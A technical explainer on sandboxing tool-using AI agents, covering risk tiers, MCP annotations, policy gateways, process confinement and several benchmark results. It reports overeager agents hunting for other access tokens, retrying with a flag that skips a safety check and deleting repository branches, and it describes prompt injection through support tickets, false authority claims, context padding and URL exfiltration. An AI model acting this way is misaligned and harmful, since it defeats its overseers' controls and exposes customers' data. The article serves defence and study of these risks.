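# Sandboxing AI agents that use tools: risk ratings, separation of tools, and isolation of database and web actions

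## How agents act through tools and what a sandbox restricts

A sandbox is an execution environment that limits which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Web browsers run code from unknown websites in a sandbox, and phones do much the same with apps. Developers now sandbox AI agents too. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and acting on the results. A tool is a function the model can ask to have run, such as a database query, a shell command or a web request. A language model without tools only produces text, but tools let it delete files or pay out money. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) therefore calls tool use the primary route by which agents cause harm in the real world.

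Sandboxing an agent means setting limits that should hold whatever the model outputs. Engineers disagree about where those limits belong. For example, a customer-support agent at an online shop might be able to read support tickets, query a database of orders, fetch web pages, run Python scripts, send email and issue refunds.

### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose a customer writes that order 48213 arrived broken. The harness, the ordinary program around the model, sends the model this message with the shop's instructions and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments the tool takes. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message, the standing instructions that come with the conversation. The model never receives the code behind a tool.

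The model then emits a structured request for the order. In the format of Anthropic's models it looks roughly like this:

```
{ "type": "tool_use", "id": "call_01",
  "name": "query_orders", "input": { "order_id": "48213" } }
```

Nothing has happened in the database yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness takes the name and arguments from the request, runs the matching code, and adds the output to the conversation under the same identifier. The output might be that the order cost $84 and the courier delivered it on 2 October. The harness then calls the model again with the full conversation. The model may now request a refund, and after that an email to the customer. This repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool or the harness reaches a cap on the number of steps.

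This arrangement helps security because ordinary code can refuse a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. The results returned to the model are harder to handle safely. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) presents the loop as an algorithm in which the program appends every tool result to the same list of messages that holds the instructions. The paper finds that all four open-source agents it examined mix trusted and untrusted text in this way. In the shop's case, the model receives a stranger's ticket alongside the shop's own rules.

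The shop also does not always control the gap. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. One request from the shop can set off several searches before the shop's harness receives anything back, so a check in the harness comes too late for such calls. The shop has to rely on whatever limits the provider offers or leave those tools switched off.

"Harness" is a fairly new word in this sense, and people use it loosely. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) uses it broadly for the whole runtime around the model, including memory, permissions and logs. The narrower sense that matters for sandboxing is the program that receives tool calls and carries them out.

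Agents often use tools that someone else wrote. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard through which outside servers offer tools to agents. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). A client in the agent's application can request a list of what a server offers, then call a tool by sending its name and arguments. Since the version of 28 July 2026, each request also includes the protocol version and client identity, so any copy of the server can answer it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

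The standard makes tool calls uniform, which Zhou and colleagues argue makes permission checks and audits easier, but it does not by itself confine anything. Its specification, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call but leaves the design of that step to application developers.

### Read, write, execute, network

The damage the support agent could do depends on four capabilities, which its six tools hand out unevenly.

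| Tool | What it does | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Returns a customer's message | Read |
| `query_orders` | Runs a query on the orders database | Read; also write, if the database account allows it |
| `fetch_page` | Retrieves a web page, such as a courier's tracking page | Read, network |
| `run_python` | Runs a script that the model has written | Execute, and possibly all the others |
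| `send_email` | Sends a message to an address | Network |
| `issue_refund` | Pays money back to a customer | Write |

Giving an agent read access is risky. An agent that can read every order can repeat one customer's home address in a reply to another. If its tools can also read files on the machine, it can expose passwords and access keys. Hostile text also reaches the agent through the content it reads.

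Writing changes things that other people depend on. The support agent could refund the wrong order or alter a delivery address. On a file system, an agent that can only write may still find a way to run code later. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's in-house attackers, points to files such as `~/.zshrc`, which a command shell executes automatically when it starts. NVIDIA therefore recommends blocking writes outside the agent's working folder and all changes to the agent's own configuration files, wherever they are.

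Execution is the hardest of the four to describe in advance. Five of the support agent's tools each do one known thing, but `run_python` does whatever the script contains, within the rights of the account that runs it. If that account can read the database password, the script can open its own connection and change orders, even though `query_orders` only reads them. According to NVIDIA, checks on tool calls can inspect the call and its arguments, but once a script has started another program, the harness can't monitor or control what that program does.

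An agent with network access can send private data it has read to someone who should not have it, which security engineers call exfiltration. It can do this by email or, less obviously, with `fetch_page`, because a web address can carry data, and requesting a page on an attacker's site delivers whatever the address contains. An agent that can both execute code and open connections can also give an attacker a remote shell, which is live control of the machine. NVIDIA lists limits on outgoing connections among its mandatory controls for these two reasons. Some pairs of capabilities are clearly more dangerous together than separately, which is an argument for keeping the tools that provide them apart.

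### Three causes of harm

An agent with these capabilities can go wrong for different reasons. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission system in the company's coding agent, distinguishes between these reasons, and the same distinctions apply to the shop.

The simplest failure is an agent misjudging what an action will affect. For example, if two customers share a surname, the agent may pick the closer match and refund the wrong one.

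In a prompt injection attack, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. A ticket might contain a line telling support staff to email the last hundred orders to a certain address "for verification". Anyone can write a ticket, so anyone can try this. NVIDIA treats injection through such outside material as the primary threat to coding agents, which may read the text in a code repository or an MCP server's reply. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and refuse to execute it, but Pirch and colleagues note that current language models cannot reliably separate data from instructions, and that there is no widely adopted method for making them do so.

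The remaining cause is an agent that goes beyond its task to finish it, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a job and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens without asking anyone. In another, a deployment command failed a safety check and the agent tried again with a flag that skipped the check. Similarly, if the refund tool were out of service, the support agent might find the payment provider's key and make the refund from a Python script. Anthropic says this behaviour is tricky to catch because the agent shows no hostile reasoning and each step looks like sensible problem-solving. However, overeagerness is not clearly distinct from error. Anthropic classes as overeager an agent that misread an instruction and deleted remote branches of a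 code repository, which could as easily be called a mistake.

Anthropic names a fourth possibility, a misaligned model that pursues its own goal, but wrote at the time of Claude Opus 4.6 that it was not seeing this in practice. That was several releases ago, so the judgement should not carry much weight now.

Anthropic argues that blocking the action is the right defence in all these cases. This is the main attraction of sandboxing, since a request can be refused without working out why the model made it. But this only covers actions that are forbidden in themselves. A sandbox will allow a refund to the wrong customer, because the refund is a well-formed call to a permitted tool. A limit can at best cap the size of such an error. NVIDIA's guidance explicitly excludes harm from inaccurate output and leaves it to the user.

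A limit is also harder to enforce against some of these causes than others. An agent that has made a mistake is not trying to get around the limit, but an overeager agent may try several ways. An attacker may have studied the defences beforehand, and Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who has read the agent's source code. A control that works well against accidents may therefore do little against injection.

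### Least privilege, complete mediation and the trouble with instructions

Two computer security principles address this. Saltzer and Schroeder included both in their 1975 design rules for shared machines, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One is least privilege, which means that a program gets only the access its task requires. The support agent, for example, could use a database account that can read orders and nothing else.

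Sometimes the most effective restriction is to take a choice away from the model. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the program already knows. In its refund example, if the order number is already known, the refund function should take no parameters and the surrounding code should supply the number. OpenAI offers this as a reliability tip, but it also improves security, because a malicious support ticket could still trigger a refund on its own order but not on anyone else's.

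*Saltzer and Schroeder Principles* reproduces the original wording of the rule of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Agents break this rule easily because they tend to have several ways to do the same thing. The shop may check `send_email` carefully but forget that a Python script can contact a mail server directly.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on their four agents and found that a sandbox can block some attacks but still leave a harmful route open. NemoClaw, which runs the whole agent inside a container and filters its network connections, stopped attempts to harvest credentials and fetch arbitrary web pages. But an attacker could still get it to message people it should not have contacted, and the same attack worked on the other three agents. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries, and they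 mostly kept the recommended default settings. The results therefore show which routes a typical installation leaves open, but give little indication of how often an attack would succeed.

A rule written into the prompt, such as "never refund more than $100 without approval", influences the model but does not enforce the limit. Pirch and colleagues point out that only the model itself applies guidance of this kind, so text that arrives later in the conversation can override it. The rule can also be lost, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Wibowo and Polyzos describe attackers who pad a conversation with harmless text until the harness drops the oldest part, including the safety instructions. Even with the rule in place, an overeager agent might interpret it as allowing two refunds of $60.

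An enforced limit sits outside the model. The refund code adds up what the shop has already paid back on the order and checks the total against the limit of 100, and no wording in a ticket can change that check. Advice to the model can still help alongside such a limit. Anthropic, for instance, scans tool results for signs of injection and adds a warning to the text before the model reads it. This may well defeat many attacks, but the company also has a separate check on the agent's actions in case it fails. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation.

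The drawbacks of a limit depend a good deal on where it is applied, and there are four options. The harness can check each tool call before it runs, usually with stricter rules for tools in higher risk tiers, which reflect the harm a tool could do. The operating system can confine the running process, so that a Python script and every program it starts are under the same restrictions. The resource can reject an action, as a database does when the agent's account lacks permission to change an order. Or developers can divide the tools between separate components, so that the one that reads strangers' tickets cannot send email or pay refunds.

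## Rating tools by risk and checking each call

The main argument for checking each tool call is that the harness receives the action in the shop's own terms. A refund request contains the tool name `issue_refund`, an order number and an amount. The operating system handles only an encrypted connection to a payment provider, which looks much the same whether the agent is refunding $8 or $8,000. A rule like "never refund more than the customer paid" is therefore easy to write as a check on the tool call, but practically impossible as an operating system restriction on the agent's process.

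Assigning each tool or call to a risk tier also lets developers limit the strictest, slowest controls to the few calls that warrant them. Most of an agent's calls are harmless, and staff who had to approve every one would soon approve them without looking. Removing every tool that could do damage would leave a customer support agent unable to help customers. OpenAI (2026) describes letting its coding agent, Codex, take routine low-risk actions inside the company without interruption, while higher-risk ones stop for review.

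Rating tools also makes it possible to apply least privilege to each task. Sidik and Rokach (2026), in *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, examined OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent program that gives every session the same 15 or more tools. A session that summarised a document used only one of the 15, but an attacker could exploit the other 14, which included a shell.

### Four schemes for rating tools

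OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* (2025) recommends rating every tool low, medium or high risk based on whether it can write or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs, and how much money is at stake. The rating then triggers an automatic response, such as a pause for further checks. Developers still have to weigh the factors against each other, since a read-only tool can need very broad permissions.

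*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei et al., 2026) describes three tiers for coding agents, based largely on how far an action's effects can spread. The read-only tier covers browsing a code repository, searching it and analysing logs. In the sandbox-edit tier, the agent can also change files, run tests and install packages temporarily, but only inside an isolated workspace. The full-access tier covers network access, credentials, deployment, publishing packages, destructive file operations and rewriting a repository's history. Fu and colleagues would require a human decision before any action in this tier, because the consequences can extend beyond the sandbox.

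These two schemes can give the same tool opposite ratings. The support agent's `fetch_page` only reads, costs nothing and needs no special account, so it looks low-risk by most of OpenAI's criteria. The three-tier scheme puts it in the highest-risk tier because it uses the network. The stricter rating seems more accurate for this tool, since a web address can carry customer data to an attacker, but requiring a person to approve every parcel lookup would be absurd.

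*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026), a test of prompt injection against agents that help run computer networks, uses four risk classes. These are low-risk reads such as fetching logs, sensitive reads such as querying the network's internal layout, low-risk writes such as opening an incident ticket, and high-impact writes such as changing a device's configuration. This scheme improves on a simple division into reads and writes because it can rank a read above a write.

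In all three schemes, the people who deploy the agent can do the rating. MCP lets the author of a tool describe its risk instead, through labels called annotations, which the protocol added in March 2025. A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), explains the four that bear on risk:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value if the author leaves it out | What an application might do with it |
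|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation step |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Calling the tool again with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Examine the output for hostile text |

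The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. An application should assume that a tool without annotations writes, may make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. Many servers provide no annotations, and applications differ in how strictly they follow the defaults.

All four names end in "hint" because the annotations aren't guaranteed to be true. The specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how an application could use a flag it can't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted applications to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The eventual compromise leaves the weight given to annotations up to each application. A sensible approach is to accept any server's label that a tool is dangerous, but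 to accept a label that a tool is safe only from servers the shop trusts. If an untrusted server falsely labels a tool destructive, the result is an unnecessary warning, but a false claim that the tool is read-only could remove the only check on it.

Most applications do not make this distinction yet. According to Model Context Protocol, they generally trust a server simply because the user installed it.

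The following table shows one way to rate the support agent's tools. It uses OpenAI's three levels but counts sensitive reads and outgoing data as risks in their own right.

| Tool | Tier | Reason | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_ticket` | Low | Changes nothing and returns only the ticket in hand | Run without asking, and treat the text as untrusted |
| `query_orders` | Medium | Changes nothing if the account is read-only, but returns names and addresses | Allow only orders that belong to the customer who wrote |
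| `fetch_page` | Medium | Changes nothing, but the address can carry data out | Allow only the couriers' tracking sites |
| `send_email` | High | Nobody can recall a sent message, and it can carry data out | Take the recipient from the customer's record, not from the model |
| `issue_refund` | High | Pays out money that may be hard to recover | Check the order and the amount, and ask a person above $100 |
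| `run_python` | High | Does whatever the script does | Switch off unless the task needs it, then run only in a confined process |

### Where a fixed rating fails

The last column of that table matters most, because a "high" rating isn't enough to decide how to handle `send_email`. Sending an email is nearly harmless when the recipient is the customer and the message concerns their own order. A support agent sends email all day, so a person can't approve each message.

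The risk of a call depends heavily on its arguments. The same refund tool can send $5 or $5,000, and the same email tool can write to a customer or a thief. In NetInjectBench, the tool that changes network configurations is the right choice in ten scenarios with a valid approval but the main danger in the attack scenarios, so no single rating for it could be correct in both.

Shells and database tools have the widest range of risk, because they take a program as their argument. A shell command can list a folder or erase a disk. An SQL query can count last week's orders or, if the database account allows it, delete them. A single rating for such a tool will cause constant interruptions if it is based on the worst the tool can do, or let the most harmful calls through if it is based on typical use.

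Some reads are riskier than some writes. Shayoni and colleagues tested a simple defence that blocked the configuration tool and left the other five tools available. It stopped every attack that aimed to change the configuration, but none that aimed to expose sensitive information, because the query for the network's layout counted as a read and was still allowed. Opening an incident ticket is a write, but it was so harmless that another defence used it as a fallback when it refused a different action. A shop that guards refunds but leaves order queries open would be making a similar mistake.

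The label may also be wrong, since a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files when an agent calls it. Accurate labels can also be misleading. IBM's documentation on annotations includes a sample tool that queries outside services, which it accurately marks as read-only and open-world. The same labels would be accurate for `fetch_page`, but an application that skips confirmation for read-only tools would then let an agent use it to send a customer's address to an attacker's site.

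A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can do. Model Context Protocol gives the example of an email search tool, whose risk can't be judged without knowing which other tools are in the session. Five proposals for new annotations are open, and several would describe properties such as whether a tool handles private or untrusted data.

### Rating the call

The obvious reply is to rate each call, including its arguments, and not only the tool. OpenAI does this for shell commands. Codex normally runs commands inside a sandbox and must ask before doing certain things outside it. In May 2026 OpenAI published examples of the rules that exempt particular commands, including this one (shortened here):

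```
prefix_rule(
  pattern = ["gh", "pr", ["view", "list"]],
  decision = "allow",
)
```

`gh` is GitHub's command-line program, and `pr` stands for pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. The pattern lists the words a command must start with, and the inner brackets give alternatives. So `gh pr view 12` matches, and the agent can run it outside the sandbox without approval. `gh pr merge 12`, which would put the change into the main code, does not match, so it gets no exemption. Other rules can block a dangerous command or require approval for it. Each command gets its own tier, so the shell as a whole no longer needs one.

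A second published rule allows `kubectl get`, `kubectl describe` and `kubectl logs`, which inspect software running on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed together. OpenAI says engineers need to inspect resources when debugging. But the resources stored on a cluster often include passwords and access keys, and `kubectl get secrets` starts with the permitted words, so the rule appears to let the agent read them if the account it uses can. Another rule or the cluster's own permissions may well prevent this. The rule still appears to be based on whether a command changes anything, the same shortcut that left sensitive reads open in NetInjectBench.

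Scott Logic, a software consultancy, points out in a guide to coding agents that text patterns can also miss a command that someone has reordered or disguised. This matters more for "block" rules, because a disguised command that fails to match one will run, whereas failing to match an "allow" rule only means the agent loses an exemption. Lists of permitted commands therefore tend to be safer than lists of forbidden ones, although they take longer to write.

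A different way to rate a call is to ask whether anyone could undo it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a check that looks for a way back before it lets an action run. A human author first sorts each tool that changes something into one of five types:

- Another tool exactly reverses it. The score is the author's confidence in that judgement, *w*, between 0 and 1.
- It is reversible under a stated condition. The score is *w* if the condition currently holds and 0 if not.
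- Another action partly makes up for it, at some loss, such as a cancellation fee. The score is *w* × (1 − loss).
- It uses something up for good. The score is 0.
- It has an effect outside the system. The score is 0.

When the agent proposes an action, the check puts together the steps that would undo it and gives the action the lowest score among them, so one irreversible step brings the score to 0. It refuses any action that scores below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.95, a loss of 0.1 gives a score of 0.855, which passes, but a loss of 0.2 gives 0.76, which does not.

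Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The average score for completing tasks rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. Retail results were poor, especially for one of the stronger models, gpt-oss-120B, which fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The check refused 150 of its attempts to return delivered items and 103 of its attempts to exchange them because both actions have effects outside the system, even though customers are often entitled to return items.

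Even the airline gains may have little to do with the scoring. In a separate test with one model, the researchers kept only the type of action that has an exact inverse. The airline has no such actions, so the check refused nearly everything, yet the score rose about as much as under the full scheme (0.087 against 0.080). The same restriction would presumably refuse every refund in the shop. The study measured only tasks completed, not harm prevented. Reversibility is a reasonable way to choose which calls need a closer look, but it isn't enough to decide whether to allow them.

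### Policy gateways

A policy gateway enforces these ratings. It is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call by written rules. It can be part of the harness or a separate program, called a proxy, between the agent and its tools. Its main jobs are to hide tools that the agent may not use, check the arguments of the calls the agent makes, and refuse anything that no rule permits. Saltzer and Schroeder called this last principle fail-safe defaults. Under it, forgetting to write a rule for a tool causes an inconvenient refusal rather than unchecked access.

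For the shop, the rule for refunds might look like this:

```
issue_refund:
  allow_if:
    - order.customer == ticket.customer
    - already_refunded + amount <= order.price
  ask_a_person_if: already_refunded + amount > 100
everything_else: refuse
```

The order's owner, its price and the amount already refunded come from the shop's records. The model supplies the order number and the refund amount, but it cannot change which customer owns the order.

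*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compares an MCP proxy, called a gateway, with the simpler alternative of telling the model which tools it may use. Each tool has a tag for its area, such as payments or analytics, and each agent has a signed token containing its role. A policy file lists the tags that each role can use. When an agent requests the list of tools, the gateway returns only those with permitted tags. It checks the tag again when the agent calls a tool, because a model can call one that wasn't on the list if it invents the name or picks it up from injected text.

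The test used 200 tasks that tempted an agent to use a tool from the wrong area. In one, a user tells an analytics agent that he is the chief financial officer and that it should override the access controls and process a refund of $5,000. Each model worked under three conditions. It could see all the tools with no guidance, or see them all with a prompt that named the permitted ones and forbade the rest, or see only what the proxy returned. These are the shares of tasks in which it chose a forbidden tool:

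| Model | No guidance | Prompt with a list of permitted tools | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a model can't successfully call a tool if the proxy blocks the call. In the middle column, the same prompt worked well on Llama and hardly at all on Qwen, a model of similar size, so a developer who tests a prompt on one model learns little about how it will work on another. False claims of authority were the most effective attack on Haiku, which chose the forbidden tool in 96% of such cases without guidance and 22% with the prompt. A list of permitted tools also makes every request longer. Uppala estimates that a list for 500 tools would add about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) each time. The proxy typically took about 1.5 milliseconds in a local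 test on one machine.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates how poorly prompts work. Uppala's main test required the models to call some tool on every task, so they could not decline. In a separate test, the models could choose not to call a tool, and 100 of the requests were impossible to satisfy with the permitted tools. Given only the prompt, Haiku made no call in 99% of those cases, the same as with the proxy. Qwen made no call in 35% with the prompt and 86% with the proxy. All three models are also small or fairly old, and a current one may well obey a list of permitted tools more reliably. The prompt is still inadequate as a security boundary, because an attacker can keep trying until it fails.

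Hiding tools can also affect ordinary work. On 140 legitimate requests, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the prompt to 82.1% with the proxy, but Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy did not refuse any permitted call, so Uppala attributes the differences to the change in which tools the models could choose.

The bigger limitation is that this proxy decides by role and tag. The second check doesn't cover the amount, so an agent with access to payments tools could still issue the $5,000 refund. Uppala also assumes that nobody has stolen the key that signs the tokens or tampered with the registry of tools. The shop would need both this kind of filter and rules on arguments like the ones above.

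### Checking calls against trusted records

NetInjectBench tests a gateway that also checks arguments. Shayoni and colleagues wrote 130 scenarios in which an agent reads a ticket, log or chat message and then chooses one tool. Forty are ordinary tasks and 80 are attacks. Half the attacks are crude, such as an order to ignore policy, and half are more plausible, such as a false claim that a manager has approved an urgent change. In the remaining ten, somebody really has approved a configuration change, so the agent should make it.

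The policy gate in this test allows a configuration change only if the company's change-management records show that it is approved. The tool, device and exact change must all match the record, the current time must fall within the agreed maintenance window, and there must be a change request number. If anything is missing or different, the gate blocks the call and does something safe instead, usually fetching logs. The attacker can write anything in a ticket but can't alter the records.

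The researchers compared this gate with an undefended agent and five other defences. Three only change the prompt, by adding safety instructions, adding the same instructions plus a reminder after the untrusted text, or putting markers around that text (spotlighting). The fourth asks the same model to judge the proposed call without showing it the untrusted text. The fifth blocks the configuration tool. The researchers ran each attack on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 240 attempts per defence.

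| Defence | Unsafe actions, crude attacks | Unsafe actions, plausible attacks | Approved changes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 0 of 30 |
| Safety instructions | 13.5% | 37.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Instructions with a reminder | 10.8% | 32.5% | Not tested |
| Spotlighting | 8.3% | 28.3% | Not tested |
| Second call to the model as judge | 5.0% | 15.0% | Not tested |
| Configuration tool blocked | 5.0% | 5.0% | 30 of 30 |
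| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0 of 30 |

The last column makes this benchmark worth taking seriously. Blocking the tool works well against attacks but makes the agent useless for any job that needs a configuration change, which a test of attacks alone would miss. The policy gate avoided this problem and blocked only about 2% of actions on ordinary tasks. Shayoni and colleagues did not test the model judge on approved changes, where results would have been most useful. The judge had no access to the approval records, so it might have blocked many approved changes.

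The gate is ordinary code that requires a valid approval, and the attackers never had one, so the zeros mostly confirm that the code works. It also worked when the researchers altered the approval records in nine ways, such as a wrong device or an expired window. The gate refused all 90 altered cases and allowed all ten valid ones. The gate would still fail if the records themselves were out of date or false. The scenarios are also synthetic and involve a single decision, whereas a real agent might fetch a log and find another malicious instruction in it.

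With the second call as judge, safety also depended on the model. Llama took no unsafe actions in 80 attacks, but Qwen took unsafe actions in 28.75% of them. Neither model took any with the policy gate, whose main advantage is that its results did not depend on the model.

A support desk can copy only part of this. The gate works because network engineers already keep formal records of approved changes. The shop has records of who placed an order, what it cost and when the courier delivered it, so the gateway can stop a refund to a stranger or one larger than the price. But the customer's message may be the only evidence that the item arrived broken, in which case the gateway has no trusted record to check it against.

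### Rules first, then a model

A developer can use a model to judge calls that written rules don't cover. Scott Logic distinguishes three kinds of check before a tool runs: pattern rules, a separate model that evaluates the call and its context, and hooks, which are small programs for decisions too complex for a pattern. A model can handle cases nobody foresaw, but an injected instruction might cause it to allow a call it should block.

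AgentWarden, Sidik and Rokach's system for OpenClaw, combines rules with a model. It predicts the type of task from the user's first message and restricts the tools accordingly, so a session for summarising documents gets 4 tools instead of 15. If it can't identify the task, which happens in about 12% of sessions, it allows only a few read-only tools.

A proxy then examines each call the agent makes. It first applies fixed rules, which takes about 0.1 milliseconds per call. These rules always block the shell and tools that start further agents, and they check for dangerous arguments, such as a command to delete everything in a folder or the path to stored login keys. The proxy then allows calls to known safe tools and sends the rest to a small language model that the researchers trained to answer "block" or "allow". The model takes most of a second or longer to answer.

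Sidik and Rokach ran 500 tasks through the system, of which 100 were attacks. It blocked 117 of 447 tool calls, including all 70 attempts to use the shell, which a rule blocks whatever the command. A fixed rating like this also stops legitimate work, since an agent that deploys software needs a shell. Of the 100 attacks, the proxy stopped 38, the agent's own model refused another 54, and the remaining 8 led to no dangerous call.

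The trained model did worse than the rules. It refused about 22 harmless attempts to write files, mostly scripts for a web server, and these made up nearly a fifth of everything the system blocked. The researchers blame the training data, because 95% of its 273 examples were labelled "block", which biases a model towards refusing. They estimate that a usable version would need at least 2,000 to 5,000 balanced examples. Another component was meant to learn from experience which tools each type of task needs, but it offered the same single tool for every task, so the system had to return to handwritten rules.

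AgentWarden's result on AgentDojo is more worrying. In this public benchmark of 949 cases, the attacker's instructions arrive inside the results of earlier tool calls, for example in an email. The attacks succeeded 90.3% of the time without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. Sidik and Rokach say this is to be expected, because the system governs tool calls and these attacks enter through tool results. That explanation seems incomplete, since an attack generally needs a tool call to do any damage. The calls probably looked ordinary. A bank transfer to an attacker uses the same tool as a transfer to a landlord, and neither a list of dangerous commands nor a small classifier can distinguish the one the user wanted. The policy gate in NetInjectBench did better because it could look up that information.

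NVIDIA warns in its guidance that even a perfect decision about a call does not control what a script does once it is running. Coding agents are especially exposed because, as Scott Logic notes, they can do little useful work without permission to run code they have just written. Some actions may never reach the gateway. When Sidik and Rokach connected AgentWarden to another agent program, DeepAgents, one DeepAgents setting ran shell commands directly on the host machine. The commands returned real files from the host, and the proxy had no tool call to inspect. Their remedy was to switch that setting off and put the agent inside a sandbox that confines the process itself.

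## Confining the running process

Every program has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox can therefore use the kernel to limit a script that no gateway has inspected. If the kernel blocks the agent's Python process from writing outside one folder, the script can't do so however the model wrote it, even if a check on the tool call missed the attempt.

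The limit also applies to every program the process starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a guide to Codex, gives git, package managers and test runners as examples. This matters for coding agents because one command often starts many others. `npm install` downloads JavaScript packages, and a package can include a script that runs during installation. A rule that matches the text of the command can check only the words `npm install`, not the script.

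A process sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the guide to the shell sandbox in Claude Code, warns that a gap in either restriction can undo the other. An agent with open network access can send away any login key it has read, and an agent that can write anywhere can alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use it to reach the network.

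### Seatbelt, bubblewrap, seccomp and Landlock

On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt, which comes with the system. The harness supplies a profile that specifies which files a process may read or write and whether it may use the network, then starts the command under that profile. The kernel applies these rules on each access, so a profile can protect a file that doesn't exist yet.

Linux has no single equivalent, so developers combine several mechanisms:

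- **bubblewrap** starts a program in namespaces, which are separate views of the machine. The program can have a file system where only one folder is writable, a process list that shows only itself and its children, and no outside network connection.
- **seccomp** filters system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Korchagin, in *Sandboxing in Linux with zero lines of code*, gives the example of an image converter that needs to read and write files but never to send or receive network data. If it tries to, the kernel can return an error or, more usually, terminate it. A seccomp filter can block network calls altogether, but it can't distinguish one file path from another.
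- **Landlock** lets an ordinary process give up access to parts of the file system. It doesn't need namespaces, which some servers disable.

According to Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025), Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access in late 2025. OpenAI has since made bubblewrap the default for files and kept Landlock as a fallback. One advantage of bubblewrap, according to *codex-linux-sandbox*, OpenAI's technical notes for the Linux version, is that it can preserve nested exceptions, such as a read-only folder within a writable one.

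However, bubblewrap protects a path by mounting something over it, which is harder if the path doesn't exist. Until March 2026, Codex protected its `.codex` settings folder only if the folder already existed, so an agent could create a missing one and fill it with its own settings. OpenAI fixed this on macOS and Linux. The Linux version now mounts the empty device `/dev/null` where the missing folder would go. Anthropic's Linux sandbox has a related limitation because it compiles its list of protected files only once, at launch. Anthropic warns that the list doesn't cover a repository the agent downloads later.

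### One Python command in a sandbox

Suppose the support agent uses `run_python` to add up refunds from a spreadsheet in `/srv/support/work`. A malicious ticket has persuaded the model to add some extra lines to the script. Instead of starting Python directly, the harness runs something like this, which simplifies OpenAI's Linux design:

```
bwrap --ro-bind / / \
      --bind /srv/support/work /srv/support/work \
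      --ro-bind /srv/support/work/.agent /srv/support/work/.agent \
      --proc /proc \
      --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
      python3 totals.py
```

The first line makes the whole file system visible but read-only. The second makes the work folder writable, and the third makes the harness's settings inside that folder read-only again. The remaining options give the script its own process list and user identities, and cut it off from the network. In OpenAI's design, a helper program also prevents the command from gaining extra privileges and loads a seccomp filter before the command starts.

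The script then tries several things:

| Action | Result |
|---|---|
| Read `refunds.csv` and write `totals.csv` in the work folder | Works |
| Add a line to `~/.bashrc`, which the shell runs when it starts | Fails, because the file is read-only |
| Start `curl`, a download program, and send the spreadsheet to an attacker | `curl` starts under the same limits and can't connect |
| Read the access keys in `~/.aws/credentials` | Works, if the account running the script can read them |
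| Print those keys | Works |

Printing the keys can leak them even though the script has no network connection. The harness adds whatever the script prints to the conversation, so the model can then put the keys in an email. The harness runs `send_email` itself, outside the sandbox.

This sandbox confines only one of the shop's six tools. The other five are ordinary functions in the harness and have the same access it does. The shop can make this setup safer by hiding the credentials file from the script or by keeping no keys on that machine.

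### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex restrict writes and network access by default once their sandboxes are running. The table compares their settings for shell commands on a developer's computer, according to Anthropic's page and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code's Bash sandbox | Codex's default sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | The user or an administrator turns it on | Automatic in the default permissions mode |
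| Writes | The working directory and its subfolders | The workspace, which includes temporary folders such as `/tmp` |
| Reads | Almost the whole computer | Broad, within the user's own permissions |
| Network | No domains allowed in advance, and a prompt for each new one | Off, and a prompt if a command needs it |
| Protected configuration | Claude Code's own `settings.json` files and the folder for managed settings | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` inside the workspace |

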